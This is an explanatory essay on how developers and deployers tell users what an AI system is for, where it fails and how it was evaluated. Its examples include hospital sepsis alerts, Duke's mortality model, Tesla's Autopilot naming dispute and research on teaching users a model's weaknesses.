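# Telling users what an AI system is for, where it fails and how it was evaluated

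## What users need to know before they rely on an AI system

Disclosure about an AI system is the information users receive about its purpose, its limits and the evidence that it works. It matters most when someone bases a serious decision partly on the system's advice, such as how to treat a patient, whether to grant bail or whether to let a car steer. Much of the theory predates present-day AI and comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Software designers, hospitals and regulators have since added guidelines, product labels and training courses.

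Some hospitals use software that alerts doctors to patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment with the right antibiotics. Suppose a doctor covering several wards at night receives an alert about a patient who had bowel surgery two days ago. The patient has a mild fever and a fast pulse, as many people do after surgery, and says he feels all right. Waiting may delay his treatment by hours if the alert is correct, but acting on a false alert means that he gets antibiotics he does not need, another patient waits, and the real cause of the fever may go unexamined.

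To decide how much weight to give an AI system's alert about a patient, a doctor needs to know what the system is for, where it fails and how it was evaluated. The alert doesn't include this information. The developer may have designed the system for people arriving at the emergency department, not a surgical ward. It may do badly on patients just out of surgery, whose vital signs are abnormal for reasons unrelated to what the system is meant to detect. And perhaps nobody has checked how many of its alerts were correct for patients like those in the doctor's hospital.

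Older alerts needed less explanation. The hospital in the interview study *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* once used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response and one for organ dysfunction. A doctor could learn that rule in a minute and work out when it would misfire. The hospital then replaced the pop-up with a machine-learning system. Such systems can seldom be reduced to a rule that anyone could memorise, so someone has to tell doctors when the system is likely to misfire.

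Clinicians do complain about this gap. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, found that their reasons for distrusting sepsis warnings included frequent false alarms, the resulting fatigue, and algorithms whose workings they could not see. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, which studied the daily use of a system called Sepsis Watch, found that gaps in knowledge and understanding were among the factors that shaped how staff adopted it. This evidence comes from interviews, so it shows what clinicians find missing but not whether they would make better decisions if they had it. Trust is also only one of the obstacles. According to *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, sepsis software had not reliably improved patients' outcomes, and fitting it into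 the work of a ward was itself difficult.

### Who holds the information

Four parties are involved in the sepsis alert. The developer builds the model and knows, or should know, what data went into it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, in this case the hospital. It chooses the wards, often sets the level of risk that triggers an alert, and decides who receives it. The doctor is the user. The patient is the person affected, who will probably never see the screen. Outside medicine, one person can fill two of these roles. A driver, for example, uses a driver-assistance system and can also be killed by its errors.

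Information has to pass from developer to deployer to user, and it can be lost at either step. The deployer has to produce some of it, since only the hospital can find out how the software performs on its own patients. Responsibility tends to fall on the user. Nurses and acute care physicians in the sepsis review ascribed final responsibility for the decision to the clinician, who usually knows the least about the model.

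The developer may not have the answers either. In Microsoft's engineering guide *How to build effective human-AI interaction*, Nushi, Amershi and colleagues ask whether anyone can state exactly which subjects a voice assistant can answer questions about, and how accurate it is on each. They concede that nobody yet knows quite how to write a user manual for such software, and add that most people don't read documentation anyway.

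### Relying too much and too little

Disclosure aims to help users rely on a system appropriately, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. A doctor overrelies on an alert that is often mistaken if she treats every patient it flags. She underrelies if, after forty false alarms, she silences a correct one. She can make both mistakes in the same week, so raising or lowering her general opinion of the software may not help much.

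These definitions depend on whether the advice was right, which the user often learns late or never. They also leave out how well the user reasoned. A careful doctor can reject an alert for good reasons and still be wrong, so her reliance can only be judged over many cases.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, is one cause of overreliance. In *Trust in automation*, a review of several decades of research, Lee and See (2004) explain that when a system is highly reliable, people can come to treat other cues as redundant and hand the task over completely. Workload adds to the problem. In experiments they report, operators with several jobs to do missed failures of reliable automation, while operators whose only job was to watch it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than novices. A doctor covering several wards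 at night is in a position much closer to that of the operators with several jobs.

The harm from both overreliance and underreliance was documented long before clinical AI. Lee and See recount how pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Human factors researchers call relying on automation when one should not "misuse" and rejecting its capabilities "disuse". The terms "overreliance" and "underreliance" are closely derived from these.

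### What disclosure is not

Disclosure about a system is different from an explanation of a single output, though people often confuse the two. A doctor might learn from an explanation that an alert fired because her patient's pulse rose and his blood pressure fell. That can be useful at the bedside, but she still wouldn't know how often such alerts are wrong or whether anyone tested the software on surgical patients. A mistaken alert can also come with a plausible explanation.

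*DR-LabStack* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) describes a website where clinicians enter laboratory values and other details and receive a verdict of high or low risk of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The site gives no patient-specific reasons for its verdict, but it shows a summary of the method and links to the research beside the form. In the paper, the developers state that the evidence does not support using the verdict to decide on a patient's care, to replace an examination of the retina, or to rule out the disease after a low result. An explanation of an individual verdict could not have supplied that last warning. Xu and colleagues also cite interviews with 21 pathologists who used an AI assistant for prostate cancer. The pathologists needed to know the assistant's limitations and its designers' aims, as well as explanations of individual decisions.

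Notice of AI use serves a different purpose from informing the system's users. A hospital gives notice when it tells a patient that software had a part in his care. The notice goes to the person affected, and its purpose may be to get consent, to be honest, or to give him a chance to object. A hospital could notify every patient even if its doctors knew nothing about where the software fails.

Developers also write technical documents for auditors, regulators and purchasing departments. These can run to hundreds of pages on data sources, statistical methods and version histories, and they should be complete, because their readers have time and are looking for faults. The doctor who gets an alert at three in the morning has to decide quickly what to do about it. Information written for her may draw on the same validation study, but she needs the few facts that would change her response to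 the alert.

### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See give the older of two main accounts of what users should know. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. In their model, information shapes beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Other factors affect each link. For example, workload and self-confidence affect the intention, and lack of time can stop a user from acting on it. Disclosure comes at the start of this chain, several steps before the user acts, which is one reason to expect that even good information will sometimes leave behaviour unchanged.

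The information that trust rests on is of three kinds, a division they take from earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray:

- Purpose is why the designers developed the automation, and whether the present use falls within their intent.
- Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation at hand.
- Performance is what it does, including its reliability and its record so far.

Purpose and performance correspond closely to the doctor's questions about what the software is for and how anyone knows it works. Her question about where it fails falls between process and performance. Lee and See address it mainly when they urge designers to show how past performance depends on the situation.

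They also distinguish three ways trust can fit a system. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. It has good resolution when differences in capability produce matching differences in trust, and it is specific when it applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A doctor who thinks the alert is "fairly good" may be well calibrated on average but not know that it is excellent in the emergency department and poor after surgery. She needs to know where the errors occur to correct that.

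Several experiments in the review support telling users about a system's limits. People kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. Pilots who knew that a flight-path predictor was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the predictor and the raw data.

Operators who had read a description of what a system was for began with high trust in its purpose, before it had any record to justify that trust. In another experiment, people had become slow to respond to an alarm that gave many false alerts. A rumour that the false-alarm rate was lower than it was counteracted the delay. Users act on what they hear about a system, true or not, so a disclosure that makes a system look better than it is may do more harm than no disclosure. Lee and See's advice is to "design for appropriate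 trust not greater trust".

They also warn that providing information is not enough to produce appropriate trust, because people take it in partly by analogy and feeling. In studies of websites, cool colours and a balanced layout were enough to raise trust. Applying all this to a hospital requires some caution, because much of the evidence comes from simulated process plants and cockpits, where operators can watch a pump or an instrument and soon see whether the automation was right. Feedback on a sepsis alert is slower and less clear, which arguably makes the doctor more dependent on what others tell her.

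### The first two of eighteen guidelines

The second account comes from software design. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a project led from Microsoft, proposed 18 rules for designers of products that use AI. Guideline 1 is to make clear what the system can do. Guideline 2 is to make clear how well it can do it, which means helping the user understand how often it may make mistakes. Guideline 11 covers explaining afterwards why the system did what it did.

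The team collected 168 candidate rules from industry guidance, articles for the general public and the research literature. Three members grouped these into 35 concepts. The team then removed any that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), not particular to AI, or too narrow (such as "establish that the bot is not human", a form of notice of AI use), which left 20. Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 in products of their choice, 13 products in all. After merging, splitting and dropping some, they had 18. Guidelines 1 and 2 began as a single rule, "set appropriate expectations".

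The main test used 49 practitioners of human-computer interaction, mostly designers and researchers, recruited through mailing lists at a large software company. Each looked for places where one feature of a popular product applied or violated each guideline. The 20 products included email, navigation, music recommendation, voice assistants and activity trackers. The practitioners produced 785 examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. Products tended to follow Guideline 1. Guideline 2 was among those that the practitioners found relevant but that designers had not widely applied.

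The standard for compliance was low. One evaluator rated Guideline 2 as clearly applied because a music service introduced its suggestions with "we think you'll like". An equivalent phrase on a sepsis alert would be useless to a doctor. Even after the team reworded the two rules, 5 of 11 experts still found them somewhat difficult to tell apart, although 10 of the 11 agreed that they meant different things.

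Amershi and colleagues developed Microsoft's guidelines carefully by the standards of the field. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared them with Google's and Apple's and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. But Microsoft's evaluation tested only whether the guidelines were relevant to a range of products and whether practitioners could understand them. No participants made decisions using a system's advice, so the evaluation could not show whether people decide better when a product follows the guidelines. Amershi and colleagues also acknowledge that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need their own guidelines.

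A follow-up study, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023), surveyed users instead of designers but still did not measure the decisions people make with an AI system. It ran a separate survey for each guideline, with 1,300 crowd workers in total. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it, then rated both and chose between them. For Guideline 1, the product was a coach for giving presentations. One version listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, and the other promised only to improve the user's style. Of 64 participants, 55 preferred the version with the list, but the list had no statistically significant effect on any of the ratings, which included trust, feeling in control and perceived usefulness. Twelve people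 preferred the version with the list because they expected more detailed feedback from it, so describing what the product could do had also raised some people's expectations.

The survey on Guideline 2 failed outright. The two versions differed in one word, with one offering designs "you might like" and the other designs "you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell them apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product would perform. Most participants therefore did not read the hedged phrasing as information about reliability, although a practitioner had accepted similar phrasing in 2019 as a clear application of the guideline.

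Averages may also hide differences between readers. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data from the 16 surveys that had worked, dividing participants by traits such as attitude to risk, and found 112 patterns that the pooled results had hidden. All of this concerns office software. Li and colleagues had excluded healthcare and self-driving cars, reasoning that such products can cause extreme harm and that experts, not consumers, should evaluate them.

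## Purpose: stating what a system is for and what it is not for

For a program that coaches people in giving presentations, a list of features may be enough, since a user who misreads it loses little. A doctor who has to act on a risk score needs a fuller statement of the system's intended use, with five parts:

- Task: what the system estimates, detects or does.
- Intended user: who should act on the output, and what training they need.
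- Intended population: the patients, cases or conditions the developers had in mind.
- Role in the decision: whether the output informs the user's judgment as one item of evidence, augments it by taking over part of the work, or replaces it.
- Out-of-scope uses: tasks, populations or situations for which the developer tells people not to use the system.

Listing out-of-scope uses helps most when a dangerous use looks like a natural extension of a safe one, even though the stated task and population already exclude it. All five parts are easier to write for a single-purpose system than for a general-purpose assistant. For a medical device, the wording also has legal consequences.

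Developers at Duke University Health System, a group of three hospitals in North Carolina, built a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, concluded that it "may be used to improve clinical and operational decision-making". A doctor could take that to cover almost any choice about an admitted patient. The details elsewhere in the paper allow a much more precise statement:

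> This model estimates the chance that an adult will die during the current hospital stay, using information recorded before the order to admit. Hospital teams can use it, together with their own assessment, to find patients who may benefit from a palliative care consultation. Scores are ready at about 5 a.m. on the day after admission. Teams should not use them to decide who gets an intensive care bed, to limit anyone's care, or for patients under 18.

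A doctor who read only the vague version would not know that the score comes between 5 and 29 hours after admission, too late for many urgent decisions. The use in palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, was also still only planned. The developers intended to evaluate it before any other use, and had not yet shown that it helped patients.

### When the purpose and the prediction differ

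Even a precise statement of purpose describes only what the developers intended. They may have trained the model to predict something else, and people may use it for another purpose once it is installed.

A model often predicts something other than what it is meant to estimate, because it learns from past records, and these may not include the quantity that matters. Hospital databases, for example, do not record how much help a patient needs. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a recorded quantity that they expect to rise and fall with the one they care about.

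In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex health needs and give them extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But because Black patients have unequal access to care, less money is spent on caring for them. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

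Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one struggles to get appointments, so her medical bills are half as large. A model trained on costs gives her a lower score. That score may forecast her spending quite accurately, so a developer who checked the scores against later bills could find nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. Correcting it would raise Black patients' share of those receiving the help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

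A hospital could use the algorithm exactly as its stated purpose described and still pass over the patients it meant to find. A purpose statement should therefore name the predicted quantity as well as the aim. "Finds patients with complex needs" gives a reader nothing to question, whereas "predicts the cost of care, as a stand-in for need" might lead her to ask which patients have less spent on their care than they need. That question would have exposed the problem, but fixing it required a change to the algorithm.

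### Why Duke ruled out decisions about intensive care

The Duke model did not have this mismatch, because its developers wanted to predict death in hospital and trained it on that outcome. They worried instead that people might use the score to give intensive care beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk, which might seem sensible because beds are scarce.

Brajer and colleagues warned against this on a one-page fact sheet for clinicians, modelled on the label of an over-the-counter drug. They saw the need for the sheet when talking with users about the different ways the scores might inform decisions. They called using the scores to prioritise patients for intensive care "especially troubling".

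The difficulty comes from the training records, which covered 43,180 hospital stays. They show who died after receiving the hospital's treatment, but not who would have died without it. Brajer and colleagues cite a 2015 study of patients admitted with pneumonia, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. Doctors had been admitting these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment had lowered their risk.

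Suppose a hospital sends all its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where 5% die, though 20% would die on an ordinary ward. Patients without asthma stay on the ward, where 10% die. The hospital's records then show a lower death rate for patients with asthma, so a model trained on those records gives these patients lower risk scores. If the hospital starts to allocate intensive care beds by score, the patients with asthma go to the ward and their death rate rises from 5% to 20%.

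More testing on the hospital's records would not reveal the danger, because the predictions stay correct as long as doctors keep treating asthma patients the old way, and become wrong when doctors act on them. Brajer and colleagues did not determine how much their own model had learned the effects of treatment, so the prohibition is a precaution.

One proposed rule would let clinicians use the score only to consider patients for services they would otherwise receive later or not at all. A patient with a misleadingly low score may then miss an additional service but keeps the usual treatment. A palliative care consultation fits the rule, but it can also lead to a decision to treat less aggressively, and distinguishing that from "limiting care" still takes judgment.

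### Showing purpose on the screen

Few users keep a fact sheet at hand, so designers also try to convey purpose through the product itself. Microsoft's *Make clear what the system can do*, a page of advice on the first of the company's 18 guidelines, describes two mistakes that users make. A fitness tracker that counts steps for walking and running may not be able to track cycling, which Microsoft calls a domain mismatch, or sleep quality, a task mismatch. The page lists five techniques that designers can combine:

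- An introductory blurb, such as a sentence at first use explaining that the tracker counts steps for walking and running.
- Exposed controls. An activity menu with only "walk" and "run" on it would suggest to a cyclist that the tracker is not for her.
- Examples of possible inputs, such as sample questions under a search box.
- A set of outputs, such as a specimen week of step counts.
- Explanations of individual results, from which users can gradually work out what the system takes into account.

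The Duke developers used something close to a set of outputs, a dashboard that listed patients with their risk scores. They built it while they were still working out how the hospital should use the model. Clinicians could filter the list by admission date or search for one patient. Brajer and colleagues report that the dashboard and the fact sheet together helped clinicians understand which decisions the model should and should not support, but they did not measure this.

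Most of these techniques are better at showing what a system can do than what people should not do with it, so prohibitions have to be stated in words. A doctor looking at a list of risk scores would have no reason to suspect that she must not use it to allocate beds, and ranking patients by risk could even encourage her to.

Users can also misread a display. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2019) describes an experiment in which 80 people watched videos of the dashboard of a Mercedes with driver assistance. Most participants without training struggled to tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. Many trained participants could tell, but they often could not explain why it had stopped.

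### When a product's name contradicts its instructions

Driver assistance is a harder case, because a product's name can suggest a different purpose from the one described in its manual. The industry's standard way to state a system's role is to use the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of automation, which are defined partly by what the driver must still do. At Level 2, the car controls both its speed and lane position, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the car can drive without anyone's help under certain conditions.

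Tesla sold Level 2 systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", although its manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers about five Level 2 systems. Each driver was told only the names of two of the systems. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, according to IIHS. Six percent thought they could safely nap, twice the figure for the others. *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by AAA, the American motoring association, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves.

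Tesla objected that the drivers in the IIHS survey did not represent Tesla owners. It had already commissioned a survey of 675 German owners. *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (Weßner, 2016) reported that 98% of them understood that the driver must keep control at all times. But the questionnaire repeated Tesla's warnings before asking owners whether they had understood them, which encourages them to say yes. Only 7% said the name had made them believe the car needed no supervision, but that is still about 47 people.

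In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested how a system's name and instructions work together, which none of these surveys could show. Ninety drivers learned to use a Level 2 system in a Cadillac. The researchers concealed its real name, Super Cruise, and called it "DriveAssist" for some drivers and "AutonoDrive" for others. Both groups received the same basic safety information, from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the car could do and how much work it saved.

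Afterwards, 88 of the 90 participants correctly described the driver's role. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations on the questionnaire, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. The system was not a collision avoidance system. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation at the wheel. Many of the differences persisted after about 35 minutes of driving, and in several situations both groups became more confident. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

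After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group, according to the trade publication ITS Digest. But the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the materials also differed. The AutonoDrive guide had a photograph of a smiling driver with both hands behind the head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video hurried through the limitations in a flat voice. Singer and Jenness measured the effect of the name and materials together, which is arguably closer to what buyers encounter.

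### The case against Tesla in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had also advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that both names were misleading and broke state law. The department adopted those findings in December (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

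Electrek, a news site openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, reports in *FSD false advertising case* that the judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous, but also found that a reasonable person could conclude from it that the car did not need constant attention.

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 Tesla avoided the sales suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, as the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

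Tesla still disputes the finding. That same month it asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). News outlets had reported no ruling by late 2026. In the filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing clear and repeated statements that it does not make the car autonomous. The company adds that the DMV called no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, an earlier response to press criticism, blamed misuse by drivers and argued that Autopilot improves safety when used properly.

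The AAA experiment partly supports this defence, since nearly everyone who received clear instructions understood that they had to pay attention. But drivers who knew their role still overestimated what the car would handle, which weakens the defence. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Tesla's own poll, part of its evidence at the hearing, also found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

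Customers have had less success than the DMV. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring class action claims over Tesla's self-driving statements, Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The court saw no proof that all of them had read the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla misled them. It does illustrate a practical problem with purpose statements, because users piece together what a product is for from many sources and may never read the official one.

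### Whether a purpose statement restrains use

The clearest evidence of use beyond a stated purpose comes from crashes. IIHS describes fatal Tesla crashes in 2016, 2018 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These cases show that some drivers ignored or never absorbed the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel, but not how common this was or whether a different name for Autopilot would have saved anyone.

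Experiments suggest that how a system is introduced to people affects how they use it. Singer and Jenness summarise a German simulator study by Körber and colleagues, in which some drivers read an introduction that promoted trust in a more automated car and others read one that lowered it. The first group looked away from the road more. When the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, they reacted more slowly and were more likely to crash.

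Users can also forget instructions. In a study by Beggiato and colleagues, again summarised by Singer and Jenness, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. They tended to forget limitations from their training that they never encountered while driving. Users seem especially likely to forget a list of out-of-scope uses, since a doctor might go months without facing a decision that the list rules out.

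When Brajer and colleagues tested the model on new admissions at the Duke hospitals, they hid the scores from clinicians. The test measured how well the model predicted deaths, but it could not show whether doctors would follow the fact sheet's prohibition when intensive care was nearly full.

Software can enforce some limits on use, so that users don't have to remember them. Drivers can switch on Super Cruise only on divided highways in its map database, and a camera checks that they are looking ahead. Duke's prohibition is harder to build into software because it concerns what a doctor concludes from a number she has already seen. A hospital could show the scores to the palliative care team and hide them from whoever allocates intensive care beds, but in a small hospital the same doctor may do both jobs.

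## Limits: describing where a system fails

A doctor can use a system exactly as its purpose statement describes and still get a wrong answer. Suppose her hospital has software for detecting collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays. When a patient with a collapsed lung stands up, the escaped air rises to the top of the chest, where it is fairly easy to see. When he lies down, the air spreads across the front of the chest and can be almost invisible. Even if she knows the software is right 94% of the time overall, she can't tell whether to trust a negative result for a patient who was too ill to stand.

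A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argues that clinicians should learn enough about a system, including its limitations, to decide whether to trust it, verify its output or reject it. It therefore makes sense to sort limits by what the user can do about them. For the X-ray software, the result might look like this:

| Kind of limit | Example | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
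| Inputs outside the system's range | An X-ray of a child, when the developer used only adults' X-rays | Ignore the result |
| Groups or case types with higher error rates | A patient with scarred lungs | Check the image herself or ask a colleague |
| Conditions that degrade performance | An X-ray of a patient lying down | Get a better image, or give the result less weight |
| Failures nobody has found yet | Unknown | Keep reading the images herself and report errors |

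Inputs outside a system's range overlap with the out-of-scope uses in its purpose statement. They are easy to miss because software meant for adults may return a result for a child's X-ray that looks just like the result for an adult's.

What a user can do about a known failure also depends on their job. A radiographer who knows about the problem can help the patient sit up before taking the X-ray, while a doctor who sees the image an hour later may only be able to discount the result. Installing the software at a hospital can also introduce failures that nobody has found yet. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a 2026 review of AI in liver medicine, warns that a model may not carry over to another institution because the patients or the equipment differ.

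### General and specific warnings

A general warning on the X-ray software might read:

> This software can make mistakes. Always use your own clinical judgment.

A specific warning, with invented figures, might read:

> This software misses about 40% of collapsed lungs when the patient is lying down, compared with 10% when the patient is standing. If you suspect a collapsed lung in a patient who was lying down, a negative result is not enough to rule it out.

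The general warning, like the disclaimers under chatbot answers, is true of every system. A doctor who heeded it could only trust every result a little less, including the correct ones, so she might replace some overreliance with underreliance. With the specific warning, she can keep trusting results for standing patients and stop trusting results for the others. But only the general warning covers failures nobody has found.

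In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose three requirements for specific warnings. They should be actionable, so that the user knows whether and how to override the system; simple enough to remember; and significant, or limited to failures that are common or have serious consequences.

Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing a known failure is often slow or risky. Retraining a model to remove one fault can create others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find. They see warnings as a way for people to work with an imperfect system in the meantime.

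### Finding failures worth a warning

The simplest way to produce a specific warning is to test the system on cases with known answers, sort them by some recorded feature, and compare the error rates. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures for deciding which groups of cases deserve a warning:

- Coverage = the system's errors in the group ÷ all its errors.
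- Error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group.

Suppose the X-ray software makes 100 errors on 1,000 images. Of the 120 images that show patients lying down, it gets 40 wrong and 80 right. This group contains 40 of the 100 errors, so its coverage is 40%. Its error ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, which means one answer in three is wrong. High coverage alone isn't enough, because a broad group such as "difficult cases" would contain many errors but also many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues set their error ratio threshold at 0.5 but suggest that a lower one may be right for medical diagnosis.

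The measures were applied to older language models on a set of school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each problem required. Five groups passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, one group passed, with 11.2% of the errors, so a user who knew about that weakness would still have had no warning of the other 88.8%.

This approach also depends on which attributes were recorded. If the hospital's database doesn't include the patient's position, the developer can't sort by it and needs an algorithm that looks for groups of failures in the images themselves.

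### Teaching people when to change their habits

A warning is useful only if people would otherwise do the wrong thing. If doctors already ignore the X-ray software when patients are lying down, telling them to do so changes nothing. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in an automated method that looks for groups of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little by default.

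The method starts with data from people who have had no lessons about the system's weaknesses. For each case, the researchers need the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer people give on their own, and whether people who could use the AI did so. An algorithm turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and then searches for regions, which are clusters around a central point. Each region comes with a rule, either to use the AI or to ignore it. If every mistake counts equally, the value of a rule is:

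gain = errors people make by default − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose people tend to ignore the AI on 100 similar images and get 30 wrong, while the AI gets 10 wrong. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 20. The algorithm adds regions one at a time, favouring those that are neither too large nor too small and where one rule is right for most cases. It discards any region that adds too little gain.

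At this stage a region is only a set of coordinates, so a language model describes it in words. The model receives 15 cases from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description that separates the two groups. The algorithm then finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the model revises the description to account for both. One region consisted of images of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the algorithm produced a busy city street as a counterexample, the model added the missing detail.

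Finally, people learn the rules through short lessons. The user sees one case from the region, with the AI's advice, and gives an answer. She finds out whether she and the AI were right, and only then sees the rule, the description of the region, how accurate people and the AI are on such cases, and a gallery of more examples. At the end, she repeats any lesson she answered incorrectly. Mozannar and colleagues supply the descriptions because participants in an earlier study had to work them out from examples, and only half did so accurately. Those who succeeded performed significantly better.

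### A gain on one task and none on the other

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with people recruited online. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Some participants took the lessons, some saw the relevant rule on screen whenever a case fell in one of the regions, and some had both.

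| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons. This was the only statistically significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who took the lessons were also about two seconds faster per image.

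It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised on examples and learned whether they and the AI were right, but never saw rules or descriptions. They reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the group without lessons, but the gap between 80.4% and 82.6% is also small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Everyone, including the people without lessons, had seen a summary card with the AI's accuracy on various kinds of image. It listed 90% accuracy for images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% for those with one to four. People who had only this specific information about the AI's limits did no better with the AI than without it.

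On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was far better than the participants, so people who distrusted an answer often had no better answer of their own. GPT-3.5-turbo also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and these explanations sometimes contained signs of uncertainty.

Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam experiment in 2025 with the same descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, but they asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each question, without having them answer it. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the improvement was large and statistically significant. People can apparently learn where a system is weak without their final answers improving, which would explain the earlier null result. But the study had no comparison group and used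 the same questions before and after the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them twice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but they trusted only two of six pilot participants to have understood the task.

They also found that, on a five-point scale of how well an automatic description matched a known weakness, Mozannar's method never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Simply giving GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common usually worked better. Some participants in the exam study may therefore have been learning rules that were only roughly right.

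### Showing the warning beside the case

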